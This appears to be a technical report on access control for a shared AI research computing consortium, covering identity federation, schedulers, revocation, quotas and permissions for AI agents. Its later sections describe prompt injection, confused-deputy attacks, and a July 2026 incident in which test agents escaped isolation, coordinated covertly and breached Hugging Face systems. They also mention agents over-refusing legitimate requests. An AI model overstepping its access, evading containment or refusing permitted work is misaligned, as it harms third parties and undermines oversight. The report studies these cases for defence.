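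GA4GH Passports apply a similar idea to health and genetic data. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards group, developed them so that a researcher could carry her approvals between repositories. A passport is a collection of visas, each a signed statement about one person. A visa may state her institution and role, or that she has accepted certain terms, is recognized as a genuine researcher or is approved to use a named dataset. Each visa also records who made the statement, when they made it and when it expires.

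Suppose University B's committee approves the doctoral student. University B signs a visa that names her and the hospital scans. When she starts a computing job at the laboratory, a service there checks the visa's signature, dataset name and expiry date, then applies the laboratory's own rules. The laboratory does not have to keep a copy of University B's approval list or contact University B for every job.

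A visa can still be valid after the decision behind it has changed. If visas last 12 hours and University B withdraws approval at a random moment, the visa will keep working for another six hours on average unless the site also checks for cancellations. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but makes the system depend more on University B's signing service. Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them, so each one should name the site that may accept it and allow as few actions as possible.

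#### Chains of delegation

The institution that signs a statement sometimes relies on another institution. Suppose University A accepts a teaching hospital's list of researchers, and the laboratory accepts University A's statements about its affiliates. The laboratory then relies on a hospital with which it has no agreement. If the hospital also accepts names from an employment agency, a clerk at the agency could make someone eligible to use the laboratory's machines.

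OpenID Federation, a standard that the AARC blueprint describes, lets two services with no direct agreement establish trust through a chain of signed statements leading to an organisation they already accept. The chain confirms that a login service is authentic and belongs to a federation, but not that its information about a particular researcher is correct, so delegated attributes need further rules.

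The consortium requires each delegation to name the attribute, the group of people it covers and an end date. The hospital, for instance, may confirm that someone works there, but may not confirm her training, approve her for the scans or pass its authority to the agency. Changes also take longer to spread through longer chains. If University A and the laboratory each make a daily copy of the list they rely on, news of a departure from the hospital can take up to two days to reach the laboratory.

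### A researcher moves to the company

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at University A has worked on project 17 for a year. On 1 February 2027 she starts a job at the company, and her PI wants her to finish the project. The data agreement for the hospital scans covers the two universities and the laboratory, but not the company.

The company now vouches for her identity. The system treats her company login as a new user, so the consortium has her sign in once with each login to link both to the same permanent identifier. At Isambard-AI she would probably also need a new invitation, since BriCS told users in 2024 to choose the identity provider that matched the email address on their invitation.

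Linking the logins also closes a gap. Suppose University A's personnel office takes a week to record her departure.

| Date | Event | Access to the scans with linked logins | Access to the scans with separate logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | She starts at the company | Yes, until the nightly update | Yes, through University A |
| 2 February | The company's employment record has arrived | No, because one of her employers is not covered | Yes, through University A |
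| 8 February | University A closes her old login | No | No |

The dataset rule requires the agreement to cover all of a researcher's employers. With linked logins, she loses access as soon as the company's record arrives, even though University A's record is still wrong. With separate logins, she could use the scans for a week while working for a company that has no right to them. To remove the remaining day of access, the company reports the move in advance and University B withdraws its approval on the morning of 1 February.

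Keeping a visiting post at University A would not restore her access, because her other employer would still not be covered. The PI can't restore it either, even if he wants her on the project, because his approval is only one of the four required and University B has refused another.

If the consortium blocked only her access to the scans, she could still open the project's folder, which may contain copies of them. It therefore removes her researcher role and closes her project accounts. Her files stay with the project, and an administrator cancels any jobs she has running or waiting.

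She might also gain the power to approve changes to the nightly job that tests the company's model, as its staff do. She could then approve a change she had requested while at University A. To prevent this, the system uses the linked identifier to match her to the request and block her approval. For a year, the company also assigns all approvals for project 17 to someone who never worked on it.

University B could let her return by signing an agreement with the company, if the terms under which it holds the scans allow commercial partners. It could base this on NIH's rules, which let an outside collaborator submit a separate request with the same title and research purpose, backed by her own institution. Meanwhile, she can use her company login and public images to test the retrained model that University B has already released to the open tier.

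## Enforcing decisions on schedulers, storage and administrative systems

The consortium's rules have no effect until a login server, scheduler or file system applies them. Many of these systems can check little more than a user's account and its group memberships, so the consortium has to express its roles and attributes as accounts and groups.

### One training job from login to saved weights

Suppose the doctoral student on project 17 wants to train a model on the hospital scans, using 16 accelerators for 48 hours.

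#### Login and scheduling

A researcher signs in through University A and opens a restricted workspace. The consortium's portal confirms that she still has her researcher role and issues a certificate for her project 17 account. The login server then checks the certificate's signature, account name and expiry time, but doesn't look up her role, training or employer.

Slurm checks the job next. In Slurm, an "account" is a budget that a project's jobs draw on, not a login. A partition is a named set of machines with its own time limit and its own list of accounts or groups that may use it. Slurm checks that the student may charge project 17's account, that this account may use the restricted partition, and that her request is within the limits on time and accelerators. Administrators have to turn these checks on, because Slurm can also record usage without refusing any jobs.

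Slurm has a few built-in roles, but they fit the consortium's roles poorly. An account coordinator can cancel a project's jobs, as a PI should be able to, but can also add users and change the account's limits. The consortium therefore has its PIs cancel jobs through the portal.

Slurm cannot evaluate the dataset rule by itself. Administrators can add a script that queries the policy decision point for each job submitted, but a slow script would delay everyone's submissions. They can instead put a gateway in front of the scheduler, such as Oak Ridge's S3M, which *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (2025) describes. A researcher gets a token from a web portal and includes it in her program's requests. S3M checks her permissions and her project's before carrying out each request, and staff can write its policies as code.

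#### The machines that run the job

Slurm assigns the job two machines with eight accelerators each. Schedulers usually let several users' jobs share a machine. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter arrangement at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Once a user's job starts on a machine, only that user's other jobs can run on it. Users can log in to a machine only while they have a job there.

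The laboratory also prevents users from seeing each other's running programs, job names and folder paths, which can reveal private information. This incidentally protected the laboratory from a Slurm vulnerability that had not yet been announced.

#### Files and containers

The job then opens the scans. On a Unix system, each file has an owner and a group, with separate read, write and execute permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. An access control list can set permissions for additional users and groups. The student's account belongs to a group that can read the scans but not change them.

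A file's owner can normally open it to everyone. The MIT team modified the operating system to prevent this, so ordinary users can share files only through approved project groups that they belong to. Each group has a data steward, usually the project leader, who approves its members. (The consortium's data stewards have a different job, which is to review exports.)

Storage servers generally leave permission checks to the machines that mount the file system (attach it as a folder). In their 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker whose own machine could mount the file system would control all the data in it. The consortium uses this arrangement to enforce its tiers. Only machines in the restricted partition mount the scans, so the student cannot access them from an open notebook, whatever groups her account belongs to.

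The student's software runs in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. The container can limit which folders and network connections the program may use. These limits restrict the student only if the site sets them, because otherwise she could change them. Security tools can also miss vulnerable software inside containers.

#### Object storage and the network

The job also reads public images from object storage, which has no real folders and supports just two basic operations, storing and retrieving objects (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*). Many object stores can check attributes, such as a label on the data or the network address of a request. The student's job has a token that lets it retrieve the public images but not store anything beside them, so the training script cannot copy scans there.

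Restricted machines have no route to the internet. Controlled jobs connect through a proxy server that forwards requests only to listed sites. Connections within the cluster need a separate check. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017) explains that research computers traditionally let users connect freely over the internal network, so each program had to authenticate its own users. MIT's firewall allows a connection only if the same user is running the programs at both ends, although project groups can allow connections among their members.

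Some high-security data centres also limit how fast data can leave, according to Guo and Tomlinson. A 400-gigabyte model would take about five minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but almost four days at 10 megabits per second. The slower speed gives staff time to notice a theft, but it also delays approved exports.

Finally, the job saves the new weights in project 17's folder. The file system checks that the student's account may write there and that the project has storage left. Nothing in the file shows that the model was trained on patient data, so its protection depends on the file staying in that folder until someone reviews it for export.

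| Check | Users and groups | Roles | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in portal or gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Login server | The account named in the certificate | No | Expiry time |
| Slurm | Users, groups and project accounts | A few fixed ones | Only through an added script |
| Login to a computing server | Users with a job there | No | No |
| Unix permissions and access control lists | Yes | No | No |
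| Container | The user who started it | No | No |
| Object storage | Yes | Often | Often |
| Outbound proxy | Only if it requires a login | No | Destination address |

### Turning rules into groups and credentials

The usual solution is to evaluate the richer rules elsewhere and send the results to the machines as group memberships. *A lightweight analysis farm for fundamental physics experiments* (2025) describes a facility that does this at login. When a user first connects, the system creates a Unix account and translates her central group memberships into Unix groups. It updates the groups at each later login and refuses anyone no longer in the central system. On the Austrian cluster, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues keep group memberships and login keys in one central service, so an institution's users "appear and disappear in one place".

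In the consortium, a program applies the dataset rule to the members of restricted projects and adds those who pass to the group that can read the scans. At 10 milliseconds per decision, checking all 150 memberships takes 1.5 seconds, so the program can run every minute.

This translation loses some of the rule. A Unix group cannot record the tier of a session, which is why the consortium also controls where the scans are mounted. Unix permissions also have no equivalent of "query" or "export", so those actions need separate services. When the student is refused because her training has lapsed, she sees only "permission denied". *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* points out that the record of a successful request doesn't show what task led to it.

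Timing is a more serious problem, because a running program normally keeps the groups it had when it started. Removing the student from a group may therefore not affect her current job. If the translation program fails, people keep their old groups indefinitely, whereas a failed policy decision point would refuse everyone, which is safer. The consortium therefore does not start restricted jobs if the group list is more than an hour old.

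A short-lived credential can encode more of the access rule than a group can. For example, a token might allow project 17 to read the scans for one hour. A 48-hour job would need to renew it 47 times, and the service that issues tokens can apply the full rule at each renewal. However, the storage system must accept such tokens, and an outage of the token service could interrupt the job.

### How long access can last after revocation

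Suppose University A closes the doctoral student's login, and the closure takes up to one hour to reach the consortium's sign-in service. Certificates last 12 hours, as they do at Isambard-AI, and jobs can run for 48 hours.

| Hours after revocation | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Just before 1 | The student gets a new certificate because the sign-in service doesn't know that her login has closed |
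| Just before 13 | She uses the certificate to submit a 48-hour job |
| 61 | The job ends |

Her access can therefore last for 1 + 12 + 48 = 61 hours unless the system rechecks or stops her sessions and jobs. That assumes the job starts as soon as she submits it, and if it waits in the queue for a day, the total rises to 85 hours. The job could also submit another job before it ends, and that job could do the same, so her access might continue indefinitely without another login. An open connection that outlasts its certificate would cause a similar problem.

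| Change | Longest access | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 hours | Nothing |
| The sign-in service checks every 5 minutes | 60 hours 5 minutes | Twelve times as many requests to partners |
| Certificates last 1 hour | 50 hours | Up to 12 sign-ins in a 12-hour day |
| Jobs last at most 12 hours | 25 hours | A 48-hour training run needs four jobs |
| All three of these limits | 13 hours 5 minutes | All the costs above |
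| Slurm rechecks authorisation when each job starts | 49 hours | One extra check per job |
| The system closes sessions and cancels jobs as soon as it learns of the revocation | 1 hour | A mistaken revocation can destroy work |

Of the three limits, shortening jobs saves the most time, but it is hard on researchers. To split a 48-hour run into four jobs, the student's program must save and reload its progress three times. If each new job waits three hours in the queue and takes 20 minutes to reload, the run takes 58 hours. Shorter certificates save 11 hours but would interrupt everyone on the system, even those without long jobs. More frequent updates from the university help little unless the other limits are already short.

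Rechecking access when a job starts takes little effort and also covers queued jobs and jobs that submit successors. Cancelling jobs is the only change in the table that removes the 48 hours entirely, but a mistaken cancellation near the end of the student's run could waste more than 700 accelerator-hours. If her program saves its progress every two hours, she can lose at most 32 accelerator-hours.

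The harm a job can do after its owner's login closes depends partly on its network access. In the open tier, the program could connect to an outside computer and let the owner keep controlling it from there. In the restricted tier, the program has no such route, and the owner cannot log in to collect the results, but the program could still damage the project's files.

The consortium rechecks every job when it starts. If someone loses access to a restricted project, it closes their sessions and cancels their jobs there. When someone leaves, it lets their open-tier jobs finish, since these involve only public data and limited computing time. Adding someone to the suspension register stops their jobs in every tier without waiting for the hourly update.

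### Quotas as a limit on misuse

Quotas limit how much computing time someone can misuse before anyone notices. Suppose the consortium's two sites have 1,000 accelerators in total. They provide 720,000 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, or 2,400 for each of the 300 projects. The student's training run uses 768, about a third of her project's share.

A monthly allowance alone leaves little time to react to a stolen login. If 1,000 accelerators were free, a thief using the student's login could use up the 2,400-hour allowance in less than two and a half hours. If each project could use only 16 accelerators at once, it would take more than six days. The limit has to apply to the whole project, because if it applied to each member separately, a thief with several members' logins could use 16 accelerators with each one.

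The limit prevents a project with an urgent deadline from using idle machines to finish sooner. The consortium lets a PI request a higher limit for a fixed period, but somebody outside the project has to approve the request.

Slurm can enforce an allowance in two ways. It can start any job while some of the allowance remains and kill the job when the allowance runs out, or it can start only jobs whose full requested time fits within what remains. The second is better for researchers, though it may reject a job that would have finished early enough to fit.

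Staff also need to see who is using the machines. *LLload* (2024) describes a monitoring tool from the MIT centre. Because the centre gives each machine to one user at a time, the tool can attribute all of a machine's load to that user without slowly adding up figures from individual programs.

### Functional zones and the NIST overlay

The student's job passes through all four functional zones described in SP 800-223, the 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues. Each zone has different weaknesses, so each needs different controls.

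| Zone | What happens there | Main reason for separate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The student logs in and transfers files | It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks |
| Management | The scheduler queues her job | Its programs act for all users and have high privileges |
| Computing | Her program runs | It runs code that users have written or downloaded |
| Data storage | The job reads scans and saves weights | Other machines enforce most of the file permissions |

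Guo and colleagues strongly recommend separate physical networks for different purposes. The management network is especially sensitive because administrators can use it to restart a machine or install a new operating system, even if the existing one has stopped responding. A user who reached this network could bypass every file permission on the machine.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234, final version May 2026) adapts general security controls to these zones. It starts from the "moderate" baseline in NIST's general security standards and adds guidance or explanation to 60 controls. NIST describes it as a foundation that organisations can customise, so the consortium can set stricter rules for its restricted tier.

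The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the reasoning about access. A site should take its requirements from the final version, because NIST may have changed the wording.

Under the draft, users who have given a second proof of identity at login can move between machines without repeating it, but should have to repeat it if they switch to another identity. The draft also adds one control to the 287 in the moderate baseline, a limit on how many interactive sessions a person can have open at once. Each site sets the limit, which may need to be higher than in an ordinary office system.

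The draft advises against automatically logging out users with running jobs, since they may seem inactive while one machine waits for another to finish. It notes that sites often set the time before users must authenticate again to "infinity". The advice concerns inactivity, so it does not prevent the consortium from stopping the jobs of someone whose access it has revoked.

In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson applied the same four zones to AI data centres in another NIST draft. In their version, the access zone may also have to filter and record requests to AI models. For the consortium, these would include researchers' queries to the company's model.

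### Administrator access

Administrators need permissions that no researcher should have, but they rarely need all of them at once. The draft overlay recommends separate accounts for administration and ordinary work, and an approved route into the management zone, such as a gateway server, that is separate from users' connections.

Temporary elevation gives someone extra permissions for one task. Prout and colleagues describe two tools that do this for MIT support staff who are not full administrators, without giving them unrestricted root access. The first lets approved staff see other users' running programs, so they can find whose job is overloading a machine. The second opens a session in which they can make a dataset, model or program readable by all users.

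Some repairs do need root access. In the consortium, repairing the storage server that holds the company's weights works as follows:

1. An administrator requests access, giving the server, the task and a time limit of two hours.
2. A second administrator, from another partner, approves the request.
3. The system issues a credential for root access to that server alone.
4. The server sends a record of each command to a separate log server, which neither administrator can change.
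5. After two hours the credential expires and the system closes the session.

Approving 20 requests a week at ten minutes each takes the approvers a little over three hours. In an emergency, one administrator can use a sealed account without approval. Using the account alerts all four partners, and someone from another partner reviews the record the next working day.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend similar human approval for critical actions in AI data centres, such as putting a new model into service. Approval is useful only if the second person understands the request, so the consortium requires each request to describe the task in plain language.

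An administrator with root access could still get around these measures by using the two hours to create a hidden account that lasts much longer, or by switching off the recording. The consortium therefore checks the server for unexpected accounts after each session and treats a gap in the log as a possible attack. Many file systems can also treat root on a computing server as an ordinary user. This blocks the simplest way to read everyone's files, but an administrator with root access can still switch to a researcher's account and read her files.

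Logging everything in equal detail would be impractical. The draft overlay gives logging in the management zone the highest priority, followed by the access zone, with storage and computing last. It warns that cutting back on records of administrators' actions may be riskier than dropping others. University B originally wanted a log entry for every read of the hospital scans. A job that reads 100,000 scans 50 times would produce five million entries, so University B agreed to one entry each time a job opens the collection.

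### The cost in speed

There is some evidence that security checks on computing servers slow down research, which is the usual objection to them. Prout and colleagues report that patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities, reduced performance by 15–40%. If the student's 48-hour job lost that much speed, it would take between 56 and 80 hours. But those patches changed how processors and operating systems work, so the figures are a poor guide to how much permission checks slow a job. Jobs that mostly use accelerators might also slow down less.

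The delay from access checks depends mainly on how often they run. If checks at login, submission and the start of a job took two seconds in total, they would add about 0.001% to a 48-hour run. Checking all 100,000 scan files individually would take about 17 minutes and add 0.6%. Checking every message between machines could add far more, because machines that train a model together exchange data constantly and often wait for one another. Prout and colleagues note that a delay of a few milliseconds, trivial on a web page, can seriously slow a job of this kind.

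The draft overlay states that encrypting traffic inside the system may be impractical for now and suggests private networks instead. But Guo and colleagues warn in the 2024 guide that direct transfers between machines' memories may bypass the operating system and its protections. A site that leaves this traffic unchecked should at least avoid running jobs from different tiers on the same part of the network.

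Some controls reduce capacity more than speed. If a user needs only two of a machine's eight accelerators, giving her the whole machine may leave six idle while other people wait. But it protects her job from other users' programs, which could otherwise try to read its data or crash the machine by using up all the memory. The consortium gives users whole machines only in the restricted tier, where a leak would do the most harm and only 15 projects are affected.

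There seem to be few published measurements of how individual access checks affect the performance of AI training jobs, so a site has to make its own. Guo and colleagues recommend testing how security tools affect performance and applying different controls to different types of machine. The consortium could run the same training job ten times with a check and ten times without it, and keep the check if the difference in performance is small relative to the protection the check gives. If the difference is large, the consortium could try running the check less often or moving it to the start of the job before deciding to drop it.

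## Granting access to software agents and automated jobs

The systems that enforce the consortium's rules check which account a request comes from, but not whether a person or a program is using that account. This matters more with AI agents than with ordinary scripts because an agent chooses its own steps and may open different files each time it does the same task.

### An agent under a researcher's own login

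The quickest way to set up an agent is to run it under the researcher's account. Suppose the PI of project 17 asks an agent to summarise last week's failed jobs. The agent only needs to read the project folder, but her role gives her eight permissions, so it could also remove members, cancel jobs, query the company's model and request exports. This arrangement is common. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that, by default, can use every connected tool and all the data at any time.

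An agent with excess permissions is more dangerous than a person with them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on agent identity, warns that agents work much faster than people, try several routes to a goal and may delete entire datasets if their access allows it.

When an agent runs under a principal investigator's (PI's) account, the log records the agent's actions under the PI's name. If a file disappears, nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted it. Security staff also cannot suspend the agent without locking the PI out.

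### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

Suppose the consortium's help desk has an agent that can read every project's job logs to explain failures. A student on an open project asks why her image-processing jobs are slow. The agent finds a similar problem in project 17's logs and sends her the relevant lines, which include the file names of hospital scans. The file system would have denied her access to those logs, but it checked the agent's permissions instead of hers. To prevent this, the agent has to pass the student's identity to the file system, which has to check her permissions as well as the agent's.

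An attacker can exploit the same weakness through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or data file that the agent will read. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) points out that such an attack does not have to get past an access check, because the agent already has permission.

#### Can agents judge for themselves?

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what a requester is entitled to. Each of its 100 tasks has two versions, one in which the request is allowed and one in which it isn't, and the agent has to look up the record that contains the deciding fact. In one example, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and company policy requires someone to have verified the recipient first.

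The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of pairs. In 78.3% of violations, the agent opened a protected record too early, which counted as a violation even if it then correctly refused the request. Only 9.3% of violations were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. Two Gemini 4 configurations opened records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. Two GPT 6.2 configurations rarely did so, but they refused 31.8–45.2% of legitimate requests.

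Zhao and Lin made the 100 tasks harder after trying them on models, so agents would probably do better on everyday requests. In a separate set of tasks, written without trying them on models first, they told four models which checks to make but not what the results would be. With these instructions, the models' success rates on the 12 tasks with restricted records rose from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%.

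The consortium should therefore name the required checks in an agent's instructions but not rely on the agent to make them. *SudoBench* (2026), another test of this kind, supports using software to enforce every refusal that a program can check.

### An agent that tunes a model

Suppose the doctoral student wants an agent to spend two weeks tuning a public image model on the hospital scans. The agent will start a training run, read the results, change the settings and try again, but it is not allowed to export the model's weights.

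The agent's language model has to run on the consortium's own machines because restricted workspaces have no internet access, and an outside provider would receive whatever the agent read.

#### Its own identity

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. The consortium's portal creates a Unix account for the tuning agent and records the student as the person responsible, along with the project, the task and an end date. Staff can then see from the log that the agent acted on her behalf, and they can suspend the agent without suspending her.

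The agent's training jobs must also run under the agent's own account. If they ran under the student's account, the agent could write a job that used her permissions.

The system treats a person and her agents as a single user when it enforces separation of duty. Otherwise, a principal investigator in the controlled tier could have an agent request an export and then approve it herself.

#### The overlap of two lists

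Let P(u) be the permissions that the student currently has, and T the permissions that the task needs. The agent gets

P(u) ∩ T,

the permissions that are on both lists. The system works this out at each request, so if her training lapses, the agent loses access to the scans as well.

| Action | Student may do it | Task needs it | Agent may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the hospital scans | yes | yes | yes |
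| Submit training jobs | yes | yes | yes, up to 40 |
| Write to one output folder | yes | yes | yes |
| Read the rest of the project folder | yes | no | no |
| Request an export | yes | no | no |
| Query the company's model for comparison | no | yes | no |

The agent could still get around the export ban by leaving a script in its output folder that requests an export when the student runs it. The portal therefore requires a second proof of identity with every export request, which a script cannot supply. The weights stay in the restricted tier until the student makes the request herself and a reviewer approves it.

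Automated jobs also need their own identities, but the permissions they need are easier to list because each job runs a fixed program. The nightly test job shows why the choice of responsible person matters. It reads the company's weights, which the PI is not allowed to read, so it would fail if it were limited to permissions she also holds. The job acts for the company instead, and the PI receives only the test scores. The job could easily become a confused deputy, which is another reason for the company to approve every change to its program.

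#### A short expiry and a budget

The tuning agent's credential lasts an hour, and the system renews it until the task ends after 14 days. This is practical with existing tools. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a GitHub app can get tokens that expire after an hour and work only for specified repositories and permissions.

A time limit alone is a weak control on a fast program. At one action per second, an agent could take 3,600 actions before its one-hour credential expired. The consortium therefore also limits the number of jobs. Forty jobs that each use eight accelerators for two hours would use 640 accelerator-hours, about a quarter of the project's monthly share.

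#### Passing permissions on

The agent may start helper agents, for example to compare several settings at once. In the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, a permission has an action a, a resource r, a budget of uses b, an expiry time e and a number d that limits how many more times agents can pass it on. A helper's permission (a′, r′, b′, e′, d′) is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

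If the tuning agent can submit 40 jobs and has d = 1, it could let a helper submit 10 of them within three days. The helper would have d = 0, so it could not pass the permission on.

These conditions limit each helper separately, so five helpers with 40 jobs each could submit 200 in total. To prevent this, the consortium also deducts the helpers' jobs from the tuning agent's allowance of 40.

#### Human approval

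The agent needs the student's approval before it deletes saved weights or uses more than 16 accelerators at once. Using more than 16 accelerators also requires approval from outside the project, as it would for a person.

Asking a user to approve every action an agent takes would be impractical. If the agent took 300 actions a day and each approval took 20 seconds, the user would spend 100 minutes a day on approvals and would probably stop reading the requests. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to the fatigue attackers exploit when they send login prompts until the victim accepts one.

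*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends writing permission requests from trusted facts, such as the task and the permission sought. The agent's own explanation is less reliable because a hidden instruction may have influenced it.

### What roles and attributes each do well

Roles suit the rules that are the same for every tuning agent. The consortium has one role template for each of four kinds of agent task, and the tuning template does not include permission to export. Covering the other rules with roles would require a separate role for each combination of project membership and kind of task, or up to 3,000 × 4 = 12,000 roles. Those roles still could not count jobs or expire automatically.

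| Part of the rules | Better expressed by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that a tuning agent may ever take | Role | They are the same for every tuning agent |
| Responsible person's current access | Attribute | It can change any day |
| End date, jobs left and times a permission may be passed on | Attributes | They differ between agents, and the number of jobs left changes as the agent works |
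| Where the agent got a dataset's name | Attribute | It can differ with every request |

The last row is a defence against prompt injection. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, a policy's author can mark certain inputs as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. The system rejects such an input if it comes only from untrusted content, but accepts it if the user's own instructions support it. The tuning agent could therefore train on the scans the student named, but not on a dataset mentioned only in a note in a downloaded file.

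*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also uses attributes. It labels agents by trust and tools by sensitivity, and one of its rules stops untrusted agents from using any tool above the lowest sensitivity level.

The consortium's agents thus follow the same role-centric design as its researchers.

### Tests of permission systems

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built AgentCap, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and issues a short-lived permission for each approved action. They tested it on two collections of simulated attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

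| Test and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, both models completed fewer tasks with AgentCap than without it. On AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 3.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed was not a problem.

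Each result comes from a single run, and nobody tried to design attacks against AgentCap in particular, so the zeros do not show that the system is unbeatable. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others used inputs or data fields that the policy did not mark.

The results also depend on who writes the policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote theirs by hand, before the tests, from descriptions of the tools and tasks. They compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a language model writes the policy for each task. Progent stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o as AgentCap, but the agent completed 59.6% of its tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 74.9% with AgentCap. The generated policies often blocked legitimate actions that the model had not foreseen.

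*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise concludes that agents need least privilege but that existing work has not solved how to write the policies. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes allowing only the operations that the user's task implies and asking the user about any others. That avoids writing a policy in advance, but vague tasks would produce many questions. The consortium can write its policies by hand because it has only four kinds of agent task, but policies for a general-purpose assistant would be much harder to write.

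Stricter protection can reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that controls where an agent may send information, much as the consortium's tiers do. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and agents completed 64.2–76.7% of their tasks. With the protection open, they completed 90.0–92.5%, but 30.0–39.5% of attacks succeeded. In a second test, completion fell to 35.0% when the system stopped suggesting ways to recover from a refusal. The consortium's refusal messages should therefore include what agents, as well as people, can do instead.

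### The July 2026 breach

These tests mostly assume that an outsider is trying to mislead the agent. In July 2026, agents caused a serious breach with no outsider involved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models, running as agents, were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. They got around those controls, exchanged information through a shared internal service and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

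Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It did not know whose agents were responsible when it published this account on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection four days later.

#### What it shows about the scope of access

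Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, agents used that credential to leave one another messages, without exploiting any flaw, according to OpenAI's technical report. Installing a package requires only read permission, so a separate, read-only credential for each run would probably have prevented this messaging and shown which run was doing what.

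The agents also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. The credentials still worked and allowed writing as well as reading. If they had been read-only or expired, the agents could have done less with them. The same could happen on a smaller scale in the consortium if a researcher left a key in a folder that an agent could read. The agent would then have permissions outside the overlap, so the consortium searches a folder for such keys before giving an agent access to it.

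Narrower credentials alone would not have kept the agents off the internet. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July the agents got back online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. An agent therefore also needs a separate machine and network limits that it cannot change.

The breach is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary research agent would behave this way, because the tests involved breaking into software and OpenAI had deliberately left out the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI later found that its usual product settings could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

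#### What changed

OpenAI is restricting outbound connections from its research systems, running high-risk code in isolated virtual machines and preventing test runs from changing their own network limits. It also monitors models' written reasoning more widely. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters.

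OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved in the company's earlier tests, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

An agent therefore needs a stopping point. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal action. Three in a row bring it to 0.27, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system withdraws all the agent's permissions. The consortium uses a simpler rule that suspends an agent after three refusals in a row and notifies the person responsible.

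### Standards for agent identity and authorisation

No finished standard fully covers access for software agents and automated jobs. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link its identity to a person's.

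The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says that the centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for "AI".) The centre has not yet published a draft project description.

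NIST separately asked for advice on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in the replies, including agent identities with limited credentials, least privilege across tools, and a software layer that enforces policy predictably.

Several existing or emerging standards cover parts of the tuning agent's design.

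| Standard | What it provides | Use for the tuning agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Cryptographic identities for running programs | Distinguishing the agent from the student |
| OAuth 2.0 | Tokens that give a program limited access | Issuing its one-hour credential |
| Rich Authorization Requests | More detailed permissions in OAuth | Naming one dataset and one output folder |
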